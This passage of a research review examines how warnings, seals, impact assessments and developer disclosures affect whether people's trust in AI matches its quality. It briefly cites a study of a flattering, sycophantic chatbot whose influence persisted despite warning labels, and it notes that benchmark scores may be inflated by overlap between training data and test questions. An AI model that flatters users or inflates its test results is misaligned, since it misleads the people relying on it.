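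People who had the advice and the notes were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. They did no better on satellite images, which people labelled with about 90% accuracy unaided. The notes didn't change how much people said they trusted the AI, so any benefit from them would not have shown up in a trust survey. Zhou and colleagues did find a large change in surveyed trust in their experiment, but that change may have done no good.

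This supports the notes less strongly than it seems to, because people with both the advice and the notes were not significantly more accurate overall than people with the advice alone in any of the tasks. With about 25 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The notes helped most clearly with the two kinds of woodpecker. People could tell these apart on their own, but the AI's wrong advice misled them. Those who also saw the notes did significantly better on these birds than those who had only the advice.

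The notes did not help people with the difficult hotel reviews. A review is either fake or genuine, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. People apparently didn't work this out, and Cabrera and colleagues suspect they did not know whether to override the AI. A note such as "for reviews like this one, the opposite answer is usually right" might have worked better. With the birds, the note named the two species the AI confused, and people could look at the picture and choose between them.

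An instruction is therefore usable only if the reader can follow it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers because it makes checking easier. But even a good source may be too technical for the woman with the blood pressure tablets, so the most useful instruction for her is probably to ask the pharmacist.

People can also learn from specific warnings when to trust a system. Cabrera and colleagues found that people who saw notes on the difficult items tended to rely on the AI more for the rest, which was the right response because the AI was 95% accurate on those. This extra reliance would be dangerous if the developers had overlooked a third group of difficult items, since people might take the absence of a note as a sign that the advice was safe. A specific warning doesn't help if it is about the wrong thing. Highlighting every uncertain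 word is precise, but it shows the model's confidence in its choice of word, which may have little to do with whether the claim is true.

The evidence for giving warnings at the moment of decision is more indirect. Cabrera and colleagues' notes appeared beside the items they described, whereas the demonstration in the skin cancer experiment came before the task and had no detectable effect. But the experiments differed in much more than timing, and neither compared the same warning at different moments. Frequent warnings can also become tiresome, so Cabrera and colleagues recommend reserving them for common or serious failures, although their participants showed no sign of fatigue over 30 items. In the review and bird tasks, people who saw the notes became more accurate over time.

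A system can also withhold advice instead of attaching a warning to it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes gave none. People using the second kind were told that it advised selectively. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they did get from the selective AI, apparently because they found it less tiring to weigh up. Those who considered themselves less knowledgeable, who also most needed help when the AI gave none, tended to accept less. The advice was always sound and the AI withheld it at random, so this second group was, if anything, becoming less willing to take good advice.

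## Do impact assessments, labels and well-being information change trust?

Seals of approval have raised trust in some experiments and made no difference in others, and governments' assurances about their own AI projects seem to have little effect on it. A short card can make an impact assessment much easier to use, but its designers did not measure whether it changed readers' trust in the system. Hardly any of these studies used a system of known quality, so they can't show whether trust became more accurate.

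### Government assurances in Belgium

In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested whether a government can persuade citizens that its AI projects deserve trust. In two survey experiments, all participants read the same introduction to three hypothetical projects of the Belgian federal government: spotting potholes, predicting fraudulent tax returns, and tracking crowds through their mobile phones to help ambulances respond faster. The introduction also mentioned that independent experts had questions about privacy and data security, and that it is not always clear how a complex AI program reaches a decision.

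Some people then read about one or more safeguards.

| Experiment | Safeguard | What the government promised |
|---|---|---|
| First | Legal | Independent data lawyers would supervise the projects, and a legal basis would set out what AI may be used for |
| First | Ethical | Decisions would be fully explainable, and AI would not look for citizens' minor mistakes |
| First | Data | The projects would use only the government's own data or, in another version, only anonymised data from private companies |
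| Second | Human control | Civil servants who understand AI would evaluate its output before any final decision |
| Second | Fairness | Civil servants would study each project for possible discrimination |
| Second | Robustness | A tamper-proof record would show who had accessed the data |

The combinations made 12 groups in the first experiment and 8 in the second, including one group in each that read only the introduction. People used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the projects and their support for the policy, and said whether they would share their data.

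The safeguards made little difference to any of the three outcomes. According to *Considering fairness in a broader sense*, an earlier presentation of preliminary results, no group in the first experiment differed significantly from the group that read only the introduction. In the second experiment, information about fairness and robustness seemed to help slightly, but Kleizen and colleagues do not consider that result reliable.

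They describe the differences as small without giving effect sizes. Their presentation lists 891 people for the first experiment and 597 for the second next to an analysis of written comments, so these figures may count only the people who commented. If they are the full samples, each group had about 75 people, and a comparison of two groups could easily miss a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. Comparing everyone who read about the legal safeguards with everyone who did not would probably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The experiments are therefore good evidence that no single assurance had a large effect, but a small effect is still possible.

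People's existing attitudes predicted their answers better than the texts did. Those who worried more about privacy trusted the projects less, supported them less and were less willing to share data. People who said they belonged to a group that faces discrimination also reported less trust and support. Those who already trusted the government and AI were more willing to share their data, but the researchers do not report whether they also trusted or supported the projects more. One participant wrote that automatic processes often "make you guilty until proven innocent". They had lost benefits after a computer mixed up a date between them and their mother.

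A paragraph about data lawyers would be unlikely to outweigh an experience like that. When Kleizen and colleagues interviewed campaign groups, the groups similarly seemed to judge government AI by well-known past failures and pay little attention to the safeguards in a particular project. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) also note that trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in the AI they use. But nearly 60% of those studies were surveys and only 12.4% were survey experiments, so most of this literature can't show that trust in institutions causes trust in AI.

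Every text in the Belgian experiments was a promise by the government about its own conduct, and none gave an error rate, an audit result or anything else a reader could check. Readers who gave these promises little weight may have been judging them sensibly, so the result is not necessarily a failure of communication. The experiments are therefore better evidence about assurances than about impact assessments, which can include measured results.

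### Explanations and control

Information about a person's own case may change trust more. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* describes two experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give citizens recommendations. In the first, with 717 people, every kind of explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation, which is an improvement only if the recommendation is good.

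*Explaining why the computer says no* (2023) compares explaining an algorithm's decision with making the algorithm open to inspection. Explanation had the stronger effect on trust, although the effects varied with the kind of decision. Publishing an impact assessment on a government website is more like opening the algorithm to inspection, because the assessment describes the system in general and claimants have to work out what it means for them.

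*Is everything under control?* reports a later Belgian experiment on a government platform for exchanging citizens' data. One group read about the control citizens would have over their data, another chose which types of data the government could share, and a third did both. The third group had relatively high trust and support, but also relatively high concern about the policy, which the researchers had not predicted. Perhaps choosing which data to share made people think about what could go wrong.

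Among people with little trust in government, those who did both were more positive than those who did only one. This is encouraging because these people are the hardest to reach with assurances. But a feeling of control can be misleading. The researchers cite work on Facebook in which privacy settings made people feel more in control, though they still had limited control over the sale of their information to advertisers. A choice about data could similarly raise trust in a government platform without making it safer.

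### The Impact Assessment Card

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tried to make an impact assessment short enough for people to use. The top of their card gives the system's name, purpose and risk level under the EU's AI Act. The middle lists benefits, risks and the measures against each risk, with a grid showing whom each one affects. It also shows what data the system collects and how accurate its models are. The bottom lists contacts for reporting a problem, the company's address and any certifications. Readers can scan a code to reach the full report.

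The researchers began with 14 design patterns from earlier work, such as traffic lights and nutrition tables. Twelve people in three focus groups (five AI developers, three compliance experts and four members of the public) then discussed what they needed and sketched their own cards. One participant wanted a star rating for safety. The researchers turned the discussions into eight requirements and revised the card until it met them. An early version had a reading level suited to 16- or 17-year-olds.

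The researchers then tested the card with 235 people in the United States: 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 people who matched the population by age, sex and race. Each person read about two hypothetical supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. They read the card for one system and a longer report with similar content for the other. After each document, the developers and experts wrote an email advising an ethics committee whether to approve the system, while members of the public wrote to the supermarket, either asking it to remove the system or thanking it for installing it. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

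| | Email quality, report | Email quality, card | Time, report | Time, card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. Members of the public with the card scored higher than compliance experts with the report. Some participants found the card too simple for a serious decision, and one complained that a filled-in box on the grid meant little without an explanation.

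Part of the improvement may come from how the emails were scored. To earn a 5, an email needed a clear recommendation and varied arguments about risks, benefits, data and safeguards, and the card sets out these same topics under headings. The card is still useful to someone who wants to complain to a supermarket and doesn't know where to start.

The study measured the quality of the email, what helped or hindered the writer, the time taken, how usable each document was and which one people preferred, but it did not measure trust. An email could score 5 whether it supported or opposed the system, so the scores also can't show whether the card led people to the right conclusion.

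Some parts of the card could raise trust without showing that the system deserves it. Bogucka and colleagues say that the company's registered address helps to reinforce readers' trust, but a company with a bad product also has an address. The models' accuracy is much better evidence, if readers notice and understand it.

Making a document easier to understand does not necessarily make people trust the system it describes more. Bogucka and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Bracamonte and colleagues compared shorter and longer versions of a model card, a summary of an AI model's uses, performance and limits. People without expertise found the short version easier to understand, but it made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy to them.

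### What a seal of approval changes

A certification label is even shorter. It is a mark showing that a product has passed an audit. The idea is that most people can't judge an AI system themselves, but they can trust an organisation that has. Labels that only mark content as AI-generated are different. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), such a label lowered the perceived accuracy of a news article by 0.163 points on a five-point scale.

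Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. They studied the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed for digital services. Companies that want the label must pass an audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. They can then use it for three years, with two further audits in that time. The survey described AI for high-stakes purposes (medical diagnosis, hiring and loans) and low-stakes ones (music, routes and price comparisons). The label increased trust and willingness to use the AI for both, but more when the stakes were high.

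It is worrying that the effect is largest here if the label doesn't cover what matters most. The interviews suggested that a label could settle concerns about privacy and data protection but would be less able to settle concerns about how well the AI performs. One of the label's criteria for reliability is that the provider takes steps to keep the service running. A diagnostic program could meet that criterion and still miss tumours. A careful company may well make more accurate products, but the label is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

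Shoppers have taken a seal to cover more than it did. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that vouched for an online shop's business and security practices but also raised customers' expectations of its products. They also cite later research in which people relied too much on web seals and misunderstood them.

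In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" led people to see the technology as more benevolent and easier to use, but did not significantly change their judgements of specific scenarios. A label can't make a car's controls easier to use, so at least that part of the effect did not reflect a difference in quality.

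### Certificates and mathematical proofs

Tausch and colleagues compared a certificate with much stronger evidence, a mathematical proof. Ordinary testing checks a program on a limited number of cases. Formal verification translates the program and the property it should have into a logical formula, and a solver searches for any input that would violate the property. If there is none, the property holds in every case. For a robo-advisor, a program that invests customers' money, the proof might show that cautious customers always get a low-risk portfolio.

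In the winter of 2024–25, 520 people in Germany imagined they had inherited €100,000 and decided how much of it to give an advisor to invest. One group had a robo-advisor with no information about its quality. A second group had a robo-advisor certified by TÜV, a German organisation known for inspecting cars. A third had a robo-advisor that came with a proof, and a fourth had a certified human advisor.

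| Advisor | Trust (1 to 5) | Sense of knowing how the advisor works (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| AI, with a proof | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed trust in the robo-advisor or the amount people invested. A test that compares ranks instead of averages also found no reliable difference in investment (p = 0.417). The researchers point out that the median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 without any assurance, but medians can jump when many people choose round numbers.

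People with the proof did feel they had a clearer idea of how the advisor worked than people with no assurance did. They had read that a computer had checked the program's results, but very little about how the program picked investments. If an assurance makes people feel well informed without informing them, they may see less reason to ask questions.

News about results had a much larger effect. After an imaginary five years, half the participants learned that the advisor had gained 10% a year and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was substantially higher after a gain than after a loss. Yet one good or bad period is weak evidence of an advisor's quality, and participants read that the state of the market was one reason for the result. They responded more to a noisy result than to a guarantee that covers every case. But the result was about money, which they presumably cared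 about most, and a proof that an advisor respects customers' preferences doesn't guarantee profit.

### Why the results on seals disagree

The study designs may partly explain why the results for the Swiss label and the German certificate differed. The Swiss survey asked the same people about AI with and without a label, which draws attention to the label and may suggest that it should matter. In the German experiment, each person saw only one advisor. The German certificate also came with a warning that it did not ensure that the robo-advisor worked correctly. Few real seals carry such a warning, and it may have prevented the kind of mistaken inference that WebTrust's customers made.

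Researchers have also proposed a "tipping point", where a label raises trust in a system that people have some doubts about but adds nothing once they trust it enough. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a version in which labels also do little for systems that people trust very little. This idea could reconcile the mixed findings, but researchers have mostly used it to explain results they already had. If labels did work this way, they would be poor at calibrating trust, because their effect would depend on what people already thought of the system rather than on whether it deserved the label.

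A certificate might also make people less watchful when they use a system. None of these experiments can show whether it does, because participants judged descriptions and never had to catch a labelled system's mistakes. Their attitudes may not predict their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels on a flattering chatbot slightly lowered people's trust in it but didn't reduce its influence on them.

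### Labels that vary with quality

A yes-or-no seal looks the same on an excellent product and on one that barely passed. Pfeuffer (2026) points out in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* that a missing seal is also hard to interpret. When certification is voluntary, a product without a seal may have failed the audit or never applied for one. A label with several levels avoids both problems, at least for products that carry such a label.

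Pfeuffer showed 100 people hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with a traffic-light label like the Nutri-Score, which grades the nutritional value of food in Europe. The label combined seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI into one grade. People trusted products with higher grades more, were more willing to use them and thought they were worth more. Their opinion of the brand did not change.

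Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a middle grade. A middling guess is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about a product, though Pfeuffer calls this a bias. Still, without a label, people will overrate bad products and underrate good ones.

The experiment shows that people can read the label, but it doesn't show that they would end up with the right level of trust. Pfeuffer deliberately used products that did not exist, to study perceived trustworthiness separately from actual trustworthiness. Randomly assigned grades would have worked just as well in the experiment.

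A test of calibration needs real systems of known quality. Suppose three diagnostic programs are right in 60, 75 and 90 cases out of 100, and people who see no label guess 75 for each. The table shows how people might respond to different labels.

| What people see | Guess for the 60 program | Guess for the 75 program | Guess for the 90 program | Average guess | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
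| No label | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 10 |
| The same seal on all three | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 11.7 |
| Grades for accuracy | 65 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 3.3 |
| Grades for data protection, with the least accurate program on top | 85 | 75 | 65 | 75 | 16.7 |

The seal made people's guesses slightly worse, the accuracy grades removed two-thirds of the error, and the data protection grades misled people badly even though they were correct. A researcher who looked only at average trust would miss this and conclude that the seal worked and that neither set of grades had any effect.

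Researchers could test whether labels affect vigilance by planting the same mistakes in labelled and unlabelled programs and comparing how often users catch them. If users caught fewer mistakes in the labelled programs, the labels would be making them less vigilant, a harm that a questionnaire about trust would not reveal.

### Telling people about well-being

None of these experiments told people how a system had affected anyone's well-being, so they don't show how publishing an IEEE 7010 assessment would affect trust. The closest evidence is the German investors' reaction to gains and losses, which suggests that people pay attention to outcomes. But those participants imagined gaining or losing their own money, whereas a daughter reading about a companion robot learns how it affected strangers in another care home.

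Nutrition and energy labels show that a long technical table can be reduced to something a shopper can take in quickly, and Pfeuffer cites evidence that the Nutri-Score can protect people against advertising claims. Bogucka and colleagues review research showing that writing "3 out of 10" instead of "30%" helps people who are less comfortable with numbers. The research also shows that red makes a risk seem larger in several cultures, so a label's colour could frighten or reassure readers without any change in the facts.

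These labels are a much weaker guide to whether well-being information would correct trust. A laboratory can measure the sugar in a jar of jam, which is the same for every buyer, but a companion robot's effect on loneliness is harder to measure and can differ between care homes. A shopper can also choose another jar, while a benefits claimant has to accept whatever system the office uses. And someone who chooses a healthier cereal because of its label hasn't had to decide how far to rely on the cereal.

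A direct test would be fairly simple. Suppose one robot eases loneliness for six residents in ten and another for three in ten. Some relatives would learn only that each maker had completed a well-being assessment, others would read the results, and the rest would get neither. All would then estimate how many residents in ten each robot helps. If the announcement raised both estimates equally, it would be working like a seal, increasing trust regardless of how well each robot works. The results would improve calibration if they moved estimates towards six for the first robot and three for the second. The Belgian experiments suggest that the announcement would have little effect, but they concerned a government and may not apply to private companies.

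The relatives should also say how much they would rely on each robot for tasks the assessment did not cover. Good results for loneliness might raise unrelated expectations, as the WebTrust seal did.

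## Does the published information deserve to guide public trust?

Much of what AI developers publish about their own systems is too selective, incomplete or out of date to believe fully, and readers who do may trust the wrong systems. Independent checks can help, but the evidence that they make companies publish more is stronger than the evidence that they make the published information more accurate.

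### Makers who assess themselves

A company that tests its own product chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, measures disclosure by developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each based on whether the company had disclosed a particular piece of information. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

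| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| Outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of its own risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well its safety measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlap with the test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell the model, and withhold risk results because these could help someone sue. Even if all the published figures are correct, someone who reads twelve sets of results about abilities and four about dangers will probably get too favourable a picture.

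The index measures disclosure, not quality, so IBM's score doesn't mean its models are safer. A company can earn some points by admitting that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it.

The case for self-assessment is that makers know their systems best and outsiders sometimes confirm their results, as the insurers' institute did with Waymo's crash record. The institute could do this because Waymo's crashes and mileage are public. Outsiders could not check a companion robot's effect on loneliness in this way unless the care homes let them collect data.

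The usual remedy is an independent audit. In Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argues that audit should be linked to trust only because a good audit can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness. Suppose half of all companion robots are good, and an auditor passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A pass then raises the chance that a robot is good from 50% to 75%, and a fail lowers it to 12.5%. If the auditor wants repeat business and passes 90% of the bad ones too, the chance stays at 50% after a pass.

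There is some evidence that outside scrutiny changes what companies publish, though it doesn't show that the disclosures are true. After seeing their first scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, and their scores rose by about 10 points. Wan and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models from theft. It found that 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, some because the researchers had asked.

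Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. One of the index's lead researchers took a job at Google, which the index scores, although the team says it had finalised the scores by then.

### Indicators that become targets

Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, warn that metrics "inherently lead to gaming". They propose an expanded version of the IEEE's well-being assessment and imagine a company applying it to an AI assistant that suggests games and stories for parents and children. One risk is that parents will spend less time with their children. Suppose the company reports how many stories children hear each week. It could raise that number by having the assistant read the stories aloud, even though parents would then read to their children less.

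O'Neill has seen similar problems in public services. In the Times Higher Education interview *Onora O'Neill*, she says that metrics for universities "sound wonderful but create perverse incentives". In her talk on rebuilding trust, she describes a midwife who complained that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. These are anecdotes, but they show that people may aim at the measure instead of the work, and that measuring may take time away from the work.

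For AI, the evidence that gaming is possible is clearer than the evidence that it happens. No company in the index adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers. Wan and colleagues say earlier editions of the index gave points for disclosures that were not useful. They don't think it helps, for example, to say that a language model can do "text generation", so the index now requires a company to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

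Havrda and Rakova recommend reassessing systems regularly, revising the indicators, letting outside bodies run the monitoring, and comparing users with similar people who don't have the system. They didn't test this plan. A comparison group helps show whether the system caused a change, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing a flattering indicator. Outside monitors could prevent that if they chose what to measure. However, participation would be voluntary and companies would at first get the results in confidence, so the public might not learn about a bad result.

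Revising the indicators makes them harder to game but also harder to compare over time. The 2025 index has 55 new indicators, 36 altered ones and nine unchanged ones. The fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that companies in general became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same caution about the figures. The evidence about particular companies is better. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Keeping a fixed core of indicators and changing the rest would allow some comparison while making gaming harder.

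### Blank sections on limitations

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, often with a model card describing each one. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 of these cards as they stood in October 2022. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations, while 74.3% had one on training. Even among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, only 39% covered limitations.

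Disclosure looks no better in a newer count. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found published technical limitations for 16.7% and a published safety-risk assessment for 9.8%.

These figures don't show that nothing improved, because the studies used different methods. Liang and colleagues searched the cards for keywords, while Erfan and colleagues used a tool that turns a model's page into a standard machine-readable record. The tool seems to miss a lot. It recorded no performance metrics for any model, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a check of 100 model cards, found evaluation metrics in more than 90%, so the true share of models with documented limitations is probably higher than 16.7%.

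A completed field may also contain very little information. Nearly all of Erfan and colleagues' records had a description, but only 211 had one that went beyond placeholder text. *AI Transparency Atlas* similarly found that cards often mention safety and limitations but rarely describe them in depth.

A blank section in a model card is less harmful than a false one, since a reader who notices the gap can leave her opinion unchanged. Most of the public will never see these cards. But a developer who builds a companion robot on an undocumented model can't warn families about limits nobody told her about.

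Filling the gaps need not take long. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. The increase gives developers a reason to write cards, but it doesn't show that the cards helped people choose better models. Users may take a detailed card as a sign of quality whatever it says. A template that required developers to write "not tested" instead of leaving a blank would at least make the gaps visible.

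### Systems that change after the assessment

The 2025 index covers the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025. OpenAI's was o3, which the company had replaced more than once by the time the index came out in December. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a catalogue of leading AI models, lists nine from OpenAI between April 2025 and September 2026, about one every two months.

Measuring well-being takes longer than that. The hypothetical study of the companion robot compared loneliness in September with loneliness in January. If the maker installed each new model as it came out, the robot could be two versions newer at the final measurement than at the first.

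Assessments should therefore include a date and the exact version they cover. All 13 companies in the index publish a change log, but at least six don't disclose how they number and retire versions, which makes it harder to match an assessment to a product. Readers can tell from a date that an assessment may have expired, but not whether the new version is better or worse. The maker could repeat a few quick tests after each update and the full study less often. Nobody has shown that this would keep the public's trust in line with the current version, and the label experiments didn't test whether readers notice a date.

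Incident reports can reveal problems that appear only after release. For example, the US investigation of the BlueCruise crashes described a limit of the cruise control that Ford's manual left out. This is good evidence that investigating individual incidents can produce information drivers need.

Incident counts are less useful. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025. The number may have risen because AI did more harm, because people used it more, or because they reported a larger share of incidents. A company that reports every incident could also look worse than one that hides them. As with Cruise's crashes, readers can infer little about risk from a count without a measure of use.

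### Should public trust be a goal?

One side of this dispute stresses that unjustified distrust does harm. Lawyers held back from using search software that could outperform human reviewers. If Waymo's taxis cause fewer injuries per mile, some people who refuse them out of mistaken fear will be hurt in ordinary cars. Good public evidence could therefore help people benefit from such systems sooner.

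The other side fears that an organisation seeking trust will use whatever produces it, including a reassuring label. O'Neill says in her lecture on audit that misplaced trust can be valuable "to those in the business of duping others". On this view, distrust can also be a reasonable demand for accountability. The Belgian who lost benefits because a computer mixed up a date had good reason to want to see an error rate before trusting the government's next AI project.

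The transparency index offers some support for the idea that wary customers get more information. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and so want more assurances. But four companies is a very small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. Unlike a business, a benefits claimant can't choose another provider, so her distrust may achieve little unless a regulator, a court or a journalist takes it up.

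Both sides can agree on publishing accurate information. Their disagreement matters most when an accurate result would make people trust a useful system less. A ministry that wants people to adopt its system will be tempted to delay publishing that result or to soften it.

### Does calibrating trust get in the way?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to making even calibrated trust the general aim. By bidirectional alignment they mean that people and AI adjust to each other, not just that AI follows people's wishes. Their example is a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as shorter. The path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Their argument has roughly six steps:

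1. Trusting an AI is only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker could also wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.
2. Calibrating trust requires a correct answer to compare the advice with, a standard that doesn't shift, and known goals and options.
3. "Small-world" problems meet these conditions. "Large-world" problems don't, because some of the possible outcomes, options or goals are unknown.
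4. Researchers now apply calibration to medical, legal and personal decisions, many of which are large-world problems.
5. In such decisions, a person can trust an AI exactly as much as its accuracy deserves and still pursue the wrong goal or use the wrong strategy.
6. To avoid this, people and AI need to work out the goals, options and strategy together. An interaction in which the person can only accept or reject advice leaves no room for that.

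They conclude that calibration is useful for small-world problems but hinders alignment when researchers use it for everything.

The first step is right, but the alternatives can also require trust, since the hiker would have to decide whether to believe the experienced person.

The second step requires too much. Nobody can know in advance whether this hiker will fall, but researchers could count the falls per thousand hikers on each path in wet weather. Benk and Sokol class problems with unknown but knowable probabilities as small-world, so some of the problems they call large-world may just be ones for which researchers lack data. Their point about shifting standards is stronger. A care home resident might grow so used to her robot that she no longer wants visitors. She would report less loneliness, but her family could reasonably doubt that the robot had done her good.

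The hiker is a poor example for the fifth step. The tool was reliable about distance, and she acted as if it were also reliable about safety. Her trust lacked what Lee and See call functional specificity, like that of someone who relies on a companion robot for medicine reminders because it is good company. The fifth step still holds if it is limited to the point that knowing the tool's accuracy wouldn't have told her that speed was the wrong thing to ask about.

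The sixth step has the least support. Benk and Sokol offer no experiment in which calibrating trust harmed collaboration between people and AI, and a system could help a person clarify her goals while also showing her how often it is wrong. They accept that trust is relevant and say they object only to using calibration beyond its scope. That objection is convincing, but the stronger claim in their title is not. They also acknowledge that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after her injury, even if her reasoning was sound.

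When deciding what to publish, it helps to separate questions that facts can settle from those that also depend on what people want. Crash rates and the share of benefit claims that an office decides wrongly can be checked, so accurate figures can guide trust. Whether a grandmother should have a companion robot or more visits from people depends partly on what she wants. A loneliness score can inform that decision but can't settle it, and a report that covers only the robot may distract her family from the option of more visits.

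### Trustworthiness first

O'Neill thinks organisations should aim to be trustworthy and let people decide whether to trust them. No organisation can obtain trust directly, because other people give or withhold it. According to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work, she thinks people must judge trustworthiness "in specific matters" before they can place and refuse trust intelligently.

For the companion robot, this would mean fixing whatever makes residents lonely, publishing good and bad results for each version, and letting outsiders check those results. If a daughter read the evidence and still refused the robot, that would not count as a failure of communication. This is a view about what organisations ought to do, and following it doesn't guarantee that people will trust them.

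Whether published information deserves to guide trust also depends on whether people can judge the evidence, and many families would need an inspector to evaluate a study of loneliness. In a lecture on the University of Cambridge website, O'Neill accepts that there is no complete answer to who guards the guardians, because all guarantees are incomplete. But a family can still ask who paid the inspector, whether the inspector has ever failed a robot, and what happened when another family complained.
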